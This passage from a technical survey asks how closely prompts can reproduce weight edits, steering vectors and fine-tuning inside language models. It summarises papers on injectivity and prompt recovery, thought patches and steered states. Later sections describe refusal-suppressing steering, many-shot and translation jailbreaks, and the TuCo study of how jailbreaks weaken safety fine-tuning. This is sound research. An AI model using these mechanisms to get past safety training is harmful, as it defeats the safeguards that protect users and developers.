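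Emulating a fine-tune also requires converting a weight update into a context. To match a fine-tuned matrix W + ΔW, a prompt would have to shift the input a by some d with Wd = ΔW a, for every token. Such a shift may not exist even for one token, because the first feed-forward matrix usually has more rows than columns. For example, suppose W turns a number a into (a, 0) and the fine-tuned matrix turns it into (a, a). Shifting a changes only the first entry of W's output, so no prompt can reproduce the second. The rest of the network might still make the model's outputs match, but the vectors inside this layer can't.

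### The identity in modern models

Models such as Llama and Gemma have no bias terms in which to make the second change, so Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, change other parameters instead. In Llama and Falcon, a rank-one change to the last feed-forward matrix is enough. In Gemma, they change a vector that scales the network's output entry by entry. They also cover mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of several feed-forward networks.

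A test of this result on Gemma 3 1B used a prompt that asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The patched model saw neither the prompt nor the words already written, and received new weights before every token. With 32-bit numbers, it chose the same token as the original model every time. With less precise 16-bit numbers, it matched on 87.5% of tokens, because the formula for Gemma involves dividing by very small numbers. A more stable version of the update raised this to 100%. Falcon matched on every token even with 16-bit numbers.

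These patches don't replace the prompt in practice, because computing them requires first running the original model with the full context and recording its states. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many updates give the same output, and that in theory a patch to the last layer alone could reproduce the context's whole effect on the output. A model patched that way would match the prompted model's output, but its earlier layers would still compute what they do without a prompt. Goldwaser and colleagues also caution that the equivalence doesn't show that a transformer actually runs this learning algorithm, and that it doesn't directly give one update that works for all queries.

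### Looking for one shared update

Dherin and colleagues used least squares to find the single update that comes closest on average, which they call a *thought patch*. They computed the patch from between 1 and 100 queries on a one-layer transformer trained on regression, then tested it on 100 other queries. A patch computed from few queries fit those queries but failed on new ones, and the gap between the two narrowed as they used more queries.

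Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, apply this to Gemma 3 1B. For examples with attention outputs a_i and shifts d_i, the best shared matrix is

Δ = (Σ_i W d_i a_iᵀ)(Σ_i a_i a_iᵀ)⁻¹

provided the inverse exists. For the two tokens in the example above, (1, 0) and (0, 1), this gives Δ = [0 0; 1 1], which is right for both. But for a third token, (1, 1), it adds (0, 2) where the context would add (0, 1). A match on the fitted examples therefore guarantees little about other inputs.

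For the part that goes into the bias, the best shared vector is the average of the shifts. Mazzawi and colleagues see this as justifying the averaging common in activation steering. On this view, a steering vector is the best constant approximation to the shift a prompt causes, but it leaves out whatever varies from token to token.

They computed patches from a handful of examples, typically five or ten, and compared the patched model, without the instruction, to the original with it:

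| Task | Original with instruction | Patched, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three digits (accuracy, %) | 100 | 100 |
| French words to English (similarity score, %) | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Spanish words to English (similarity score, %) | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Rewriting toxic sentences (toxicity left, %) | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Naming a country's capital (accuracy, %) | 79.0 | 47.6 |

The arithmetic score is somewhat inflated, because it is the best result over ten steps on a test set of only 20 problems. On toxic sentences, the patched model removed as much toxicity as the prompted one but preserved the meaning less well (62.2 against 68.1 on a similarity score). The result for capitals is the most surprising, since the model already knows the capitals and the patch only has to make it output them.

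Mazzawi and colleagues also put invented dictionaries into the weights, so that the patch had to add information. With 32 entries, the prompted model answered every query correctly and the patched one answered 91%. When they reworded the queries, the patched model's accuracy fell to 42.7%, and even with four entries it fell from 100% to 83.3%. The patch had partly fitted the wording of the queries, which they acknowledge as a limitation of the method. So a prompted and a patched model can agree on one set of questions but not on rephrased versions of them.

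### Training a gradient step to imitate a prompt

Least squares finds a weight update by fitting the prompted model's states, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains on the prompt's text. Such fine-tuning often fails to give the model abilities it would have with that text in its prompt. For example, a model fine-tuned on the sentence "Evan Armstrong is the first person to visit Mars" often can't complete "The first person to walk on Mars is", though a model with the sentence in its prompt can. This failure is known as the *reversal curse*. Zhang and colleagues add that fine-tuning on a single fact often fails to override what the model has already learned or to make the model infer the fact's logical consequences.

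They tried to fix this by changing the model's starting weights so that one gradient step would have the effect of a prompt. For a context c and a question q, the procedure first takes an ordinary training step on c:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(c, θ)

where L measures how badly the model predicts the text of c. It then compares the updated model, which sees only q, with the original model, which sees c and q together. The KL divergence between their predictions is the error to reduce, and the procedure reduces it by adjusting θ, the weights *before* the step. An extra term keeps the model good at ordinary text. Repeating this over many contexts is *meta-training*, because the model is being trained to learn well from a later training step.

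Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, after a little training to familiarise it with the format of each dataset. When the facts in the context and the question came in the same order, meta-training worked very well. On the reversed facts it helped substantially but less. They also tested it on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and on WikiText, where the model has to continue text from Wikipedia. The scores below are accuracy in per cent from a version trained on correct answers instead of the prompted model's predictions, which gave very similar results:

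| Model | SQuAD | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Original with the context in its prompt | 87.7 | 43.0 |
| Original after one step on the context | 47.3 | 29.1 |
| Meta-trained, after one step | 58.6 | 37.2 |
| Meta-trained LoRA, after one step | 72.0 | 38.3 |

Full meta-training recovered 28% of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting on SQuAD and 58% on WikiText. Restricting the update to a LoRA correction raised these shares to 61% and 66%. Zhang and colleagues think the restriction helps by preventing overfitting. The improvement also fits with the low-rank updates in the identity, but the experiment doesn't show that the two updates are alike.

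The gain came from the contexts. Most of the improved answers on SQuAD required the gradient step, and a step on an irrelevant passage lowered performance. But the updates didn't combine well. After 16 passages, the model meta-trained on single passages scored 39.6%, below the original model's 42.6%. A version trained to take in 16 at once reached only 46.6%. By contrast, a prompt can hold several passages, as long as they fit.

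The ability to turn contexts into weight updates was also mostly limited to the kind of text the model was trained on. When Zhang and colleagues meta-trained a model on WikiText and then fine-tuned it on SQuAD, one step on a passage gave 47.8%, practically the same as the 47.3% without any meta-training.

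## Which internal states a prompt can reach

An internal state is *prompt-reachable* if some hard prompt produces it in the unmodified model. The original model, when prompted, can match a fine-tuned copy internally only if the copy's states are prompt-reachable. Most vectors are not prompt-reachable, because a model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window (the longest text it can read) has only finitely many prompts, while its states are points in a continuous space. Further argument is needed to show whether the states that a weight change produces are reachable.

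### Different prompts, different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give a transformer different states at the last token, which makes the map from prompts to these states *injective*. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random initial weights. The result is surprising because several steps in a transformer seem to lose information, such as attention, which averages many values into one.

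The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' last states as a function of the model's weights. With smooth activation functions, this function is *real-analytic*, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. One setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different last states rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting by hand, in which an attention head attends almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. Random weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same last state. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair shares a last state is also zero.

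Nikolaou and colleagues show that training doesn't move the weights into the exceptional set. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't flatten a region with volume into a set with none. One can still build exceptions on purpose, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding.

They also looked for collisions in trained models. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two shared a last-token state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared all the results. They found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs in each of two models.

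### Recovering the prompt

Injectivity means that the states determine the prompt, and an algorithm called *SipIt* recovers it from the states at every position in one layer. It starts at the first position and runs the model on candidate tokens until one gives the observed state. It then keeps that token and tests candidates for the second position, where the state depends only on the first two tokens. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million trials, whereas guessing whole prompts could take 50,000²⁰.

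Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, using GPT-2 Small's internal states. It recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidate tokens in random order, instead of using gradients to choose them, took over an hour. SipIt also tolerates noise, as long as the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates' states. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that anyone who stores a model's internal states is in effect storing the user's text.

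### Steered states

Mishra and colleagues ask the opposite question, whether every steered state has a prompt that produces it. If so, the map from prompts to states would be *surjective* onto the steered states. They prove three theorems, each showing that the map is almost surely not surjective. The theorems allow a candidate prompt of any length up to the context window and compare any position in it with any steered position, so they cover prompts placed before the content.

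The first theorem is about random steering vectors. Suppose steering changes the state at the first position from r to r + λv. The result equals a reachable state r′ only if v = (r′ − r)/λ. There are only finitely many such vectors, so a random v has zero probability of being one of them. At later positions, steering also changes the earlier states that the model attends to, so Mishra and colleagues use the real-analytic argument again, this time treating the distance as a function of both the weights and v.

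The second theorem covers difference-of-means vectors, the usual steering vectors in practice. These are not random, because they are computed from the same model's states on two contrasting sets of prompts. The theorem requires at least two prompts in each set, because with only one in each, the vector is r′ − r, where r and r′ are the model's states on the two prompts. Adding that vector to r gives r′, which a prompt can reach.

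The proof of the second theorem also assumes that no position has the same token in all the prompts of a set. Chat models normally violate this assumption, because they receive every request inside the same template and so the first token is always the same. Mishra and colleagues nevertheless say the assumption holds for all practical sets. The gap may be easy to repair, because the assumption only helps to construct one setting of the weights without a collision, and another setting might also work.

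The third theorem covers a vector v chosen so that the steered state at one position equals the state that another prompt produces. Such a v always exists. But the same v is added again at the next position, where the model also attends to earlier states that still differ between the two runs. Under the theorem, the two runs' states almost surely differ at this next position.

The theorems in Mishra and colleagues' paper are about internal states, and very different states can give nearly the same outputs. The theorems therefore leave open whether a prompt can match a steered model's answers, although the paper sometimes describes the result as showing that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour. In the paper's comparison of attack success rates, some models comply about as often under a simple text attack as under steering.

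### A steered model as a fine-tuned one

Steering has the same effect as editing a layer's bias, or adding one if the layer has none, so the theorems apply to at least one kind of weight change. For states of 2,048 dimensions, the edit changes only 2,048 numbers.

Suppose someone turns the chat model into a compliant copy this way, with a difference-of-means vector in layer 10. Without any prompt, the copy and the original have identical states below layer 10. The second theorem implies that almost surely no hard prompt gives the original the copy's state at the output of layer 10, even at one position. This rules out the strictest grade of representational equivalence for that target.

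Mishra and colleagues do not prove this for fine-tuning in general. The same method might work, because if the model and its loss are real-analytic, the weights after a fixed number of gradient steps on fixed data are a real-analytic function of the starting weights. But a proof would still have to show that the distance between the fine-tuned and prompted states is nonzero for at least one choice of starting weights. The statement would also need exceptions, since fine-tuning only the upper layers leaves the lower layers' states reachable.

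### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested the claim on the chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They used two steering vectors, one to suppress refusal and one to induce an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary states, but with steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token produced a state close enough to the steered one.

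They then made SipIt take the nearest token at each position anyway. This usually recovered the original prompt exactly, and the model answered that prompt as it would without steering. Stronger steering didn't make the states match other tokens. Steering had therefore moved the states away from the original ones without bringing them closer to those of another prompt.

However, SipIt only tests prompts of the same length as the original. At the first position, it compares the steered state with one state per vocabulary token, so an exact match was very unlikely. If a prompt came before the content, the content's first token could have far more possible states.

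The second experiment allowed such prefixes. Mishra and colleagues put between 1 and 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. They fed the steered model's answer to both the steered model and the original model with the prompt, and measured the distance between the two models' states at each token. In Llama, the states were closest with no examples. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often stopped refusing, but its states were even farther from the steered ones. In Qwen and Gemma, the distance rose only slightly, and the success rates followed different patterns.

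They conclude that examples and steering get past refusal by different mechanisms. This may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. They used no control with harmless prefixes of the same length, so the distance may have grown only because any long prefix changes the states. The measure of success was also crude, since it counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. In one sample with 64 examples, Llama answered a request for a hacking program by describing a social media campaign for network security.

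The distance to the steered state can also be misleading. Suppose steering moves a state 3 units along the refusal direction, and a prefix moves it the same 3 units plus 8 units in an unrelated direction. The prefix has exactly reproduced the change along the refusal direction, but the state is 8 units from the steered state, compared with 3 units without a prefix. Measuring the shift along the refusal direction separately would distinguish this case from one in which the prefix causes no shift in that direction.

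Mishra and colleagues describe their remaining attempts as preliminary. They adapted GEPA, the prompt optimiser of Agrawal and colleagues, to search for a prompt that produces the steered answer. GEPA usually produced a prompt that contained part of that answer and asked the model to continue it. In the sample they show, Llama 3.1 8B still refused, and its internal states did not align with the steered ones.

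In another attempt, the prompt contained the whole steered answer and an instruction to copy it. Llama 3.2 1B copied it word for word, so the outputs matched, but its internal states at those words still differed from those produced by steering. However, copying an answer from the prompt doesn't count as emulation.

They also trained soft prompts of 1 to 15 vectors, a separate one for each request, but these also failed to reproduce the steered answer. In their example, the best soft prompt had four vectors and produced a fragment of code that started mid-line. Replacing its vectors with the nearest real tokens brought back the refusal. The theorems don't cover soft prompts, and four vectors of 2,048 numbers each leave a lot of freedom to fit one text, so the training may have missed a soft prompt that works.

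### The trouble with exact equality

The main objection to the non-surjectivity result is that even two paraphrases don't produce exactly equal internal states. By the injectivity theorem, "Answer in French" and "Reply in French" almost surely give different states at every later token, even though either instruction can be used in place of the other. If no two different prompts can produce exactly equal states, we learn little about steering when a steered model's states don't exactly match those from any prompt.

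On real hardware, a prompt may fail the test when compared with itself, because running a model on several inputs at once can change the rounding and give the same prompt slightly different states in different batches. Mishra and colleagues had this problem with SipIt. In batch mode, they counted a token as a match if its distance was about a tenth of the next best token's. They confirmed exact matches only by running inputs one at a time.

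A more useful question is how close a prompt can come, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. The finite number of prompts doesn't by itself rule out a close match. For every point in a 2,048-dimensional ball to lie within a tenth of the ball's radius of some reachable state, there must be at least 10²⁰⁴⁸ reachable states. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are that many prompts of about 400 tokens. But real prompts don't spread their states evenly, so this count doesn't show that a close match exists.

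Finite precision also weakens the exact results. If each of the 2,048 numbers has 16 bits, the state at one position can take at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ values. There are more prompts of 1,932 tokens than that, so some of them must share a last-token state. Injectivity then fails for long prompts, though the chance of finding a collision by sampling ordinary text may be negligible. Similarly, a steered state could turn out to be reachable by some prompt. Matching the states across a whole answer is harder, because there are fewer prompts of 128,000 tokens than possible combinations of states at 67 positions in a single layer.

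Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in their tests on models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, and the smallest distances were larger than without rounding. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this kind of rounding, but they found similar results on a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B.

### Measuring closeness against a paraphrase

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) take an answer that a model wrote under an instruction and feed it back to the model with and without that instruction. At each token, the difference between the model's internal states in the two runs is the shift that the instruction causes, so prompting amounts to steering with a different vector at every token. They found that the shifts are large at some tokens and almost zero at others, so adding the same vector at every token imitates them poorly.

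They built a closer imitation by letting the strength depend on the state. At each token, the method adds

α · max(0, w·h + c) · z

to the state h, where z is a fixed direction, w and c determine how strongly to steer at this token, and α sets the overall strength. In effect, this adds one unit to the feed-forward computation, so the result is again a weight-edited model. One version steers in a single layer and another in all layers. For training, they either minimised the distance to the prompted model's states or maximised the probability of the prompted model's answer.

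To measure the match, they divided the distance between the steered and prompted shifts by the size of the prompted shift. A perfect match scores 0, and the unsteered model scores 1. They also computed this score between different instructions for the same trait. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the all-layer version trained on states was closer to the prompted model from layer 10 onwards than these instructions were to one another. Constant vectors added to all layers and trained the same way also had low scores, and adding them changes only the model's biases.

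A prompt nearly reaches the internal states of these weight-edited models, since distance is the same in both directions. In the deeper layers, the prompt's states are closer to the edited models' states than to those produced by a paraphrase of the prompt. Assuming the theorems extend to trained vectors, they still apply to these models, but the remaining difference would hardly matter for most purposes. However, Heyman and Vandeputte trained the edits to imitate a prompt, so a close match is much less surprising than it would be for an ordinary fine-tune.

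The imitation also worked less well for instructions about format, such as writing in a certain number of sections. These are the percentages of such instructions that two models followed:

| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 72.5 | 85.7 |
| One layer, trained on states | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| One layer, trained on answers | 62.8 | 66.1 |
| All layers, trained on states | 48.8 | 71.3 |
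| All layers, trained on answers | 69.0 | 71.9 |

For several types of instruction, training on states barely reduced the distance. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that a single direction per layer can't capture what the prompt does for these instructions. Training on answers did better because it could produce the right output through other states. Part of the gap to prompting arises because some instructions contain a number, which the method can't take as input. According to the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method is for single instructions and not yet for full system prompts.

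### Matching one attention head

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves an exact match, but only for the output of a single attention head with all the other states held fixed. Under a mild condition, appending a prompt token to the input has the same effect on that output as adding a certain vector to the state of the last input token.

Suppose the last input token has an attention weight of 1 (before the weights are scaled to add up to one) and a value of 10, and the prompt token has a weight of 3 and a value of −2. Together they contribute a weight of 4 and an average value of (10 − 6)/4 = 1. Steering can therefore produce the same result without the prompt token by changing the last input token's weight to 4 and its value to 1. The condition ensures that some direction changes the token's weight without changing its value, so steering can set the two separately.

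The vector depends on which token is reading the context. It works for another token only if the two tokens' queries differ solely in directions that don't affect the match. Otherwise, the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from the set of queries for which the vector works. With one prompt token, at most two directions affect the match. Each further prompt token can add another, so if queries have 128 dimensions, a prompt of 128 tokens can make every direction affect the match. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the errors grew with this distance and generally with the number of tokens. Zhu and Zhu say that equivalence for the full model is beyond the scope of their work.

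They also found, on four models and five tasks, that steering only the last prompt token often kept much of the effect of steering every token. After that token, the model runs normally, although it can still attend to the altered state. The effect may persist through that state or through the words already written, and Zhu and Zhu did not determine which. If the words are enough, a model can continue a steered behaviour from ordinary states that a prompt can reach.

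### Steering and examples as changes of belief

A looser correspondence concerns only outputs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use the same Bayesian picture as Wolf and colleagues, in which a prompt is evidence about which behaviour is at work. They add that steering changes the prior odds. For N examples and steering strength m, the formula is

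log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log of the prior odds without steering, and the constants a, γ and α come from fitting the formula to a model's answers. The two effects add up, so one can trade steering for examples. With a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model reaches even odds after 36 examples without steering, 16 at strength 1, and 4 at strength 2.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as psychopathy, and up to 128 examples in the prompt. On data not used to fit the formula, the predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples were needed to make the model adopt the persona at each steering strength, with a correlation of 0.97.

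Because α is positive, each example adds less evidence than the one before. But Wolf and colleagues assumed that the evidence per sentence never falls below a fixed minimum, so their formula may underestimate how long a prompt has to be, at least for prompts made of examples like these.

Mishra and colleagues object that steering and examples are not equivalent mechanisms, since steering can produce states that no examples can. The formula is consistent with this because it describes the probability of an answer, not the states behind it. It fits averages over many prompts better than individual prompts, and it breaks down when the steering is very strong. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering had no clear effect on behaviour in some models, such as Phi-4 Mini.

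## How close prompted models come to fine-tuned ones inside

An exact match between a prompted model's internal states and a fine-tuned model's is unlikely, so it is more useful to ask how close a prompt can get. A simple yardstick is the *distance ratio*,

R = ‖h_p − h\*‖ / ‖h₀ − h\*‖

where h\* is the target's state at some content token, h₀ is the original's state there without a prompt, and h_p is the original's state there with one. A ratio of 0 is an exact match, and a ratio of 1 means that the prompt has brought the original no closer. If the two distances are 8 and 10, the ratio is 0.8, and the prompt has closed a fifth of the gap. Heyman and Vandeputte scored steering in the same way, except that their target was a prompted model.

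The ratio depends on both the direction and the size of the shift that the prompt causes. If this shift is m times as long as the shift from fine-tuning, and c is the cosine of the angle between the two, then

R² = 1 − 2mc + m².

R is smallest when m = c, where it equals √(1 − c²). With a cosine of 0.6, the ratio can't fall below 0.8 however strong the prompt's effect is. Closing half the gap requires a cosine of at least 0.87. If the prompt's effect is too strong, it can leave the model farther from the target than it started. With a cosine of 0.6 and a shift twice as long as the fine-tune's, the ratio is 1.6.

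As with steered states, the ratio can be poor even when the match is good in the part of the state that matters. In the example with distances of 8 and 10, fine-tuning might have moved the state 6 units along a direction that makes the model comply and 8 units in perpendicular directions that don't affect compliance. A prompt that reproduces only the 6 units closes just a fifth of the gap, even though it reproduces all of the change that makes the model comply.

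The ratio also needs a baseline. Two copies of the original model fine-tuned on the same data in different random orders will differ somewhat. If their internal states are 7 units apart, and a prompt brings the original's states within 8 units of one copy's, then the prompted model is nearly as close to that copy as the other copy is.

The ratio is best computed separately for each layer. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) measures how far a model's states move when the prompt changes, relative to the size of the states. The movement was smallest when both prompts asked about the same attribute at the same level of detail, but it grew with depth in all six groups of prompt pairs. An average of raw distances over all layers would therefore mostly reflect the late ones.

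### The missing experiment

A direct experiment would search for a hard prompt that minimises this ratio for a fine-tuned target, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest work is a bachelor's thesis by Akar (2026), *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, which searches for text that reproduces the states of a steered model.

The simpler of its two tests used a steering vector that makes a model answer English requests in German. The search looked for a string of 20 tokens to place after the request. It scored each string by the squared distance between the states it produced and the steered states, in four layers. The comparison covered only the chat template's tokens between the request and the answer, because these are the same for every request. These are the percentages of answers in German:

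| Model | New string for each request | One string, requests used in the search | One string, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.7 | 90.0 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 96.7 | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0 | 95.0 | 96.7 |

Steering Gemma directly at the same template tokens gave 90%, so the text worked nearly as well as the steering vector it imitated. Scoring strings by Gemma's internal states also worked better than scoring them by its output. When Akar instead searched for strings that made a fixed German opening sentence more probable, Gemma answered in German only 36.7% of the time, although a different sentence might have worked better.

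The outputs matched much better than the states. The distance to the steered states fell during the search but changed little after about 100 of the 250 steps. Soft prompts got closer than ordinary tokens did. With steering at half strength, soft prompts made Gemma answer in German 96.7% of the time, compared with 53.3% for ordinary tokens. Replacing the soft vectors with the nearest real tokens eliminated the German answers.

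Another limitation of this test is that a string placed after the request can't change the states of the request itself. Akar also tried placing the string before the request. Gemma then answered in German 60% of the time when the search had to match only the states at the template tokens, but 33.3% of the time when it also had to match those at the request's tokens. The definition of representational equivalence requires this harder match.

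The strings also seem to shift the model's states in a useful way mixed with irrelevant ones. For each of 30 requests, Akar measured how the optimised string had shifted Gemma's states, then used these shifts as steering vectors in place of the strings. Steering each request with its own shift produced German answers 50% of the time, compared with 66.7% when every request was steered with the average of the 30 shifts. Averaging may keep what the shifts have in common and cancel much of the rest. If so, the distance ratio would understate how well the strings imitate the steering.

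The other test used a vector that suppresses refusal. Steering Gemma at the template tokens made it comply with 50% of 22 harmful requests, according to a strict classifier, while the optimised strings made it comply with only 27.3%. In a related pair of experiments, Akar found no strong difference in how closely the searches matched the German states and the refusal-suppressing ones. Similarly close matches to two targets' internal states can therefore leave a larger gap in behaviour for one target than for the other.

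Akar suggests taking the target states from another model that already has the desired behaviour. Using a fine-tuned copy as that model would provide the missing comparison between the internal states of prompted and fine-tuned models. The experiment should also include a plain instruction as a baseline. Akar used "Please answer in German" only as a starting point for the search, so the thesis does not show how close ordinary instructions come to the steered states.

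### The same examples in the prompt and in the weights

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, directly compared prompted and fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks, though they did not search for the best prompt. They gave models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families a few worked examples, either in the prompt or as training data, and measured the cosine similarity between the prompted and fine-tuned models' attention-layer outputs at the answer's tokens. Similarity was low overall, but higher near the first and last layers than in the middle, where the researchers expect the model to process the examples as a whole.

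This is evidence against the idea that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning on the same examples. But it doesn't give a distance ratio, which also requires the original model's states without the examples. Two attention outputs can have a low cosine similarity even if the prompt has moved the original model a long way towards the target. The models' answers often differed too, so some of the difference in states may reflect different behaviour.

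Mishra and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, by training the weights to reproduce the prompted model's attention outputs without the examples in the prompt. In some runs, they followed this with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. These are accuracies in per cent for Qwen3 4B with four examples:

| Task | Examples in prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning | Matching prompted outputs of attention | Matching, then fine-tuning |
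|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 85.4 | 65.2 | 82.7 | 90.4 |
| Science questions, multiple choice | 87.7 | 88.3 | 90.4 | 91.7 |
| School mathematics | 76.4 | 70.9 | 77.4 | 73.6 |
| Science questions, written answers | 37.5 | 35.0 | 6.9 | 40.8 |

On the first three tasks, matching the prompted model's internal states was enough to reproduce most or all of its accuracy. This failed on written science answers, so closer internal states don't guarantee similar outputs. The training made the attention outputs much more similar overall, but the remaining error was evidently enough to make answers wrong when they had to match the correct text exactly.

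Ordinary fine-tuning and training to match the prompted model also changed the weights in different ways. Mishra and colleagues compared the LoRA corrections learned in each run and found that the directions from one kind of training were almost perpendicular to those from the other. When they trained a model to match the prompted one first and fine-tuned it afterwards, the final correction still shared about 39% of its directions with the correction from matching. So a weight change that imitates a prompt exists, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples doesn't produce it.

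A gap between prompted and fine-tuned models in the middle layers may have causes other than the change in weights. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) compares pairs of prompts given to the same model, one in natural language and one produced by an optimiser. It applies the output matrix to the last token's state in each layer and computes the KL divergence between the resulting predictions. In instruction-tuned models, the predictions started out similar, diverged gradually in the middle layers and became similar again in the last few. Two prompts can therefore produce similar outputs through different internal states, even when the weights are the same. A study of prompted and fine-tuned models needs such a pair as a control, to show how much of the gap is left after subtracting the difference that a change of prompt can produce.

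### Prompted and fine-tuned experts

Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods in a larger study, *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*. They turned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Phi-4 14B into "experts" in six areas, including spatial, numerical and social thinking. They made each expert once with a system prompt that told the model to focus on the area, and once with a LoRA correction trained on text about that area.

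Fine-tuning moved the six experts 1.4 to 6.8 times as far apart as prompting did, and the difference grew with depth. Sourati and colleagues measured the distance between two experts as 1 minus their CKA. If prompted experts had an average CKA of 0.98 and fine-tuned ones 0.90, for example, the distances would be 0.02 and 0.10, a ratio of 5. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show whether either group moved far from the original.

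The comparison also doesn't show how far a prompted expert is from the fine-tuned expert in the same area, because it was made within each group of six. Two groups could have the same spread but lie far apart, or one could have a much smaller spread and still lie in the middle of the other.

CKA also does not capture one of the main effects a prompt can have. It subtracts each model's average state, so the score would not change if a system prompt shifted every text's state by the same amount. The success of constant steering vectors suggests that prompts do shift states partly in this way. Some of the difference between prompting and fine-tuning may therefore be an artifact of CKA.

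The prompted and fine-tuned experts might also have differed in how strongly they specialised. Each fine-tuned expert predicted text from its own area better than the original model did, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 22% to 40% lower on average. For the prompted experts, Sourati and colleagues counted words from the area and had another model rate the generated text. These tests don't show whether the two kinds of expert were equally specialised.

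The brain scans give better evidence that prompting and fine-tuning change different things. Sourati and colleagues tested how well each expert's internal states predicted activity in different brain regions while people listened to stories or read passages. For the region associated with each specialty, they ranked the six experts on this and measured how far above chance the matching expert ranked. Neither method was consistently better. On the story data, the prompted spatial expert ranked 0.86 places above chance on average, while the fine-tuned one was exactly at chance. But fine-tuning did better with the numerical experts. So the internal states of two experts with the same specialty can predict brain activity differently, even if both experts seem specialised in what they write.

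Larger changes in a model's internal states did not indicate more specialisation. Sourati and colleagues also fine-tuned models on text in different styles, such as pirate English. These models differed from one another nearly four times as much as the experts did, but their differences didn't match the brain regions in the same way. Among the fine-tuned experts, larger differences were associated with poorer matches.

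### How jailbreaks change the fine-tuned part

A prompt seems most likely to come close to fine-tuning when the goal is to undo safety training, because the original model already has the abilities it needs. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measured how jailbreaks change the effects of fine-tuning inside a chat model.

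Their method needs both the chat model and the pretrained model from which the developer made it. At each layer, the chat model adds some update to its current state x. The same layer of the pretrained model, given that same x, would add a different update. The chat model's update is therefore the sum of two parts,

f_chat(x) = f_pre(x) + [f_chat(x) − f_pre(x)]

where f_pre(x) is the pretrained part and the bracket is the fine-tuned part. This split is exact for any fine-tuned model. Nuti and colleagues add up each part over all the layers at the last token and compute the *tuning contribution*,

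TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

where F is the sum of the fine-tuned parts, P is the sum of the pretrained parts, and the size of a vector is the sum of its entries' absolute values. If P has size 80 and F has size 20, the fine-tuned share is 0.2.

They prove that if the fine-tuned share stays small through all the layers, the chat model's final state must be close to the pretrained model's. But the bound is loose because it contains a factor of (1 + K)^L, where L is the number of layers and K limits how much a layer's update can change when its input changes. With K = 1 and 32 layers, this factor is over four billion. The experiments therefore give better evidence than the bound does that the share matters.

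One experiment multiplied the fine-tuned part by a number between 0.75 and 1.25 while the model ran. On Llama 2 13B, multiplying it by 1.25 raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Scaling the fine-tuned part can therefore affect behaviour directly.

There were three kinds of jailbreak: strings found by an optimiser, translations of the request into languages with little training data, and long prompts with many examples of harmful compliance. All three lowered the fine-tuned share on harmful requests. The share was also tested as a way to tell prompts with an optimised string from prompts without one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the score was between 0.78 and 1.0 for four of the five models and 0.65 for the fifth.

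In Llama 2 13B, the share was highest for requests in English, followed by Japanese, Hungarian, Swahili and Malayalam. This order roughly matches how common the languages are on the web. Gemma 7B also had a higher share in English than in Swahili or Malayalam, but its share in Japanese was mostly lower than in those two languages. For the prompts with many examples, the share fell in both sizes of Llama 2 and in Gemma 7B as the number of examples grew. In Llama 3 8B, it fell only up to 13 examples, by which point the model already complied often.

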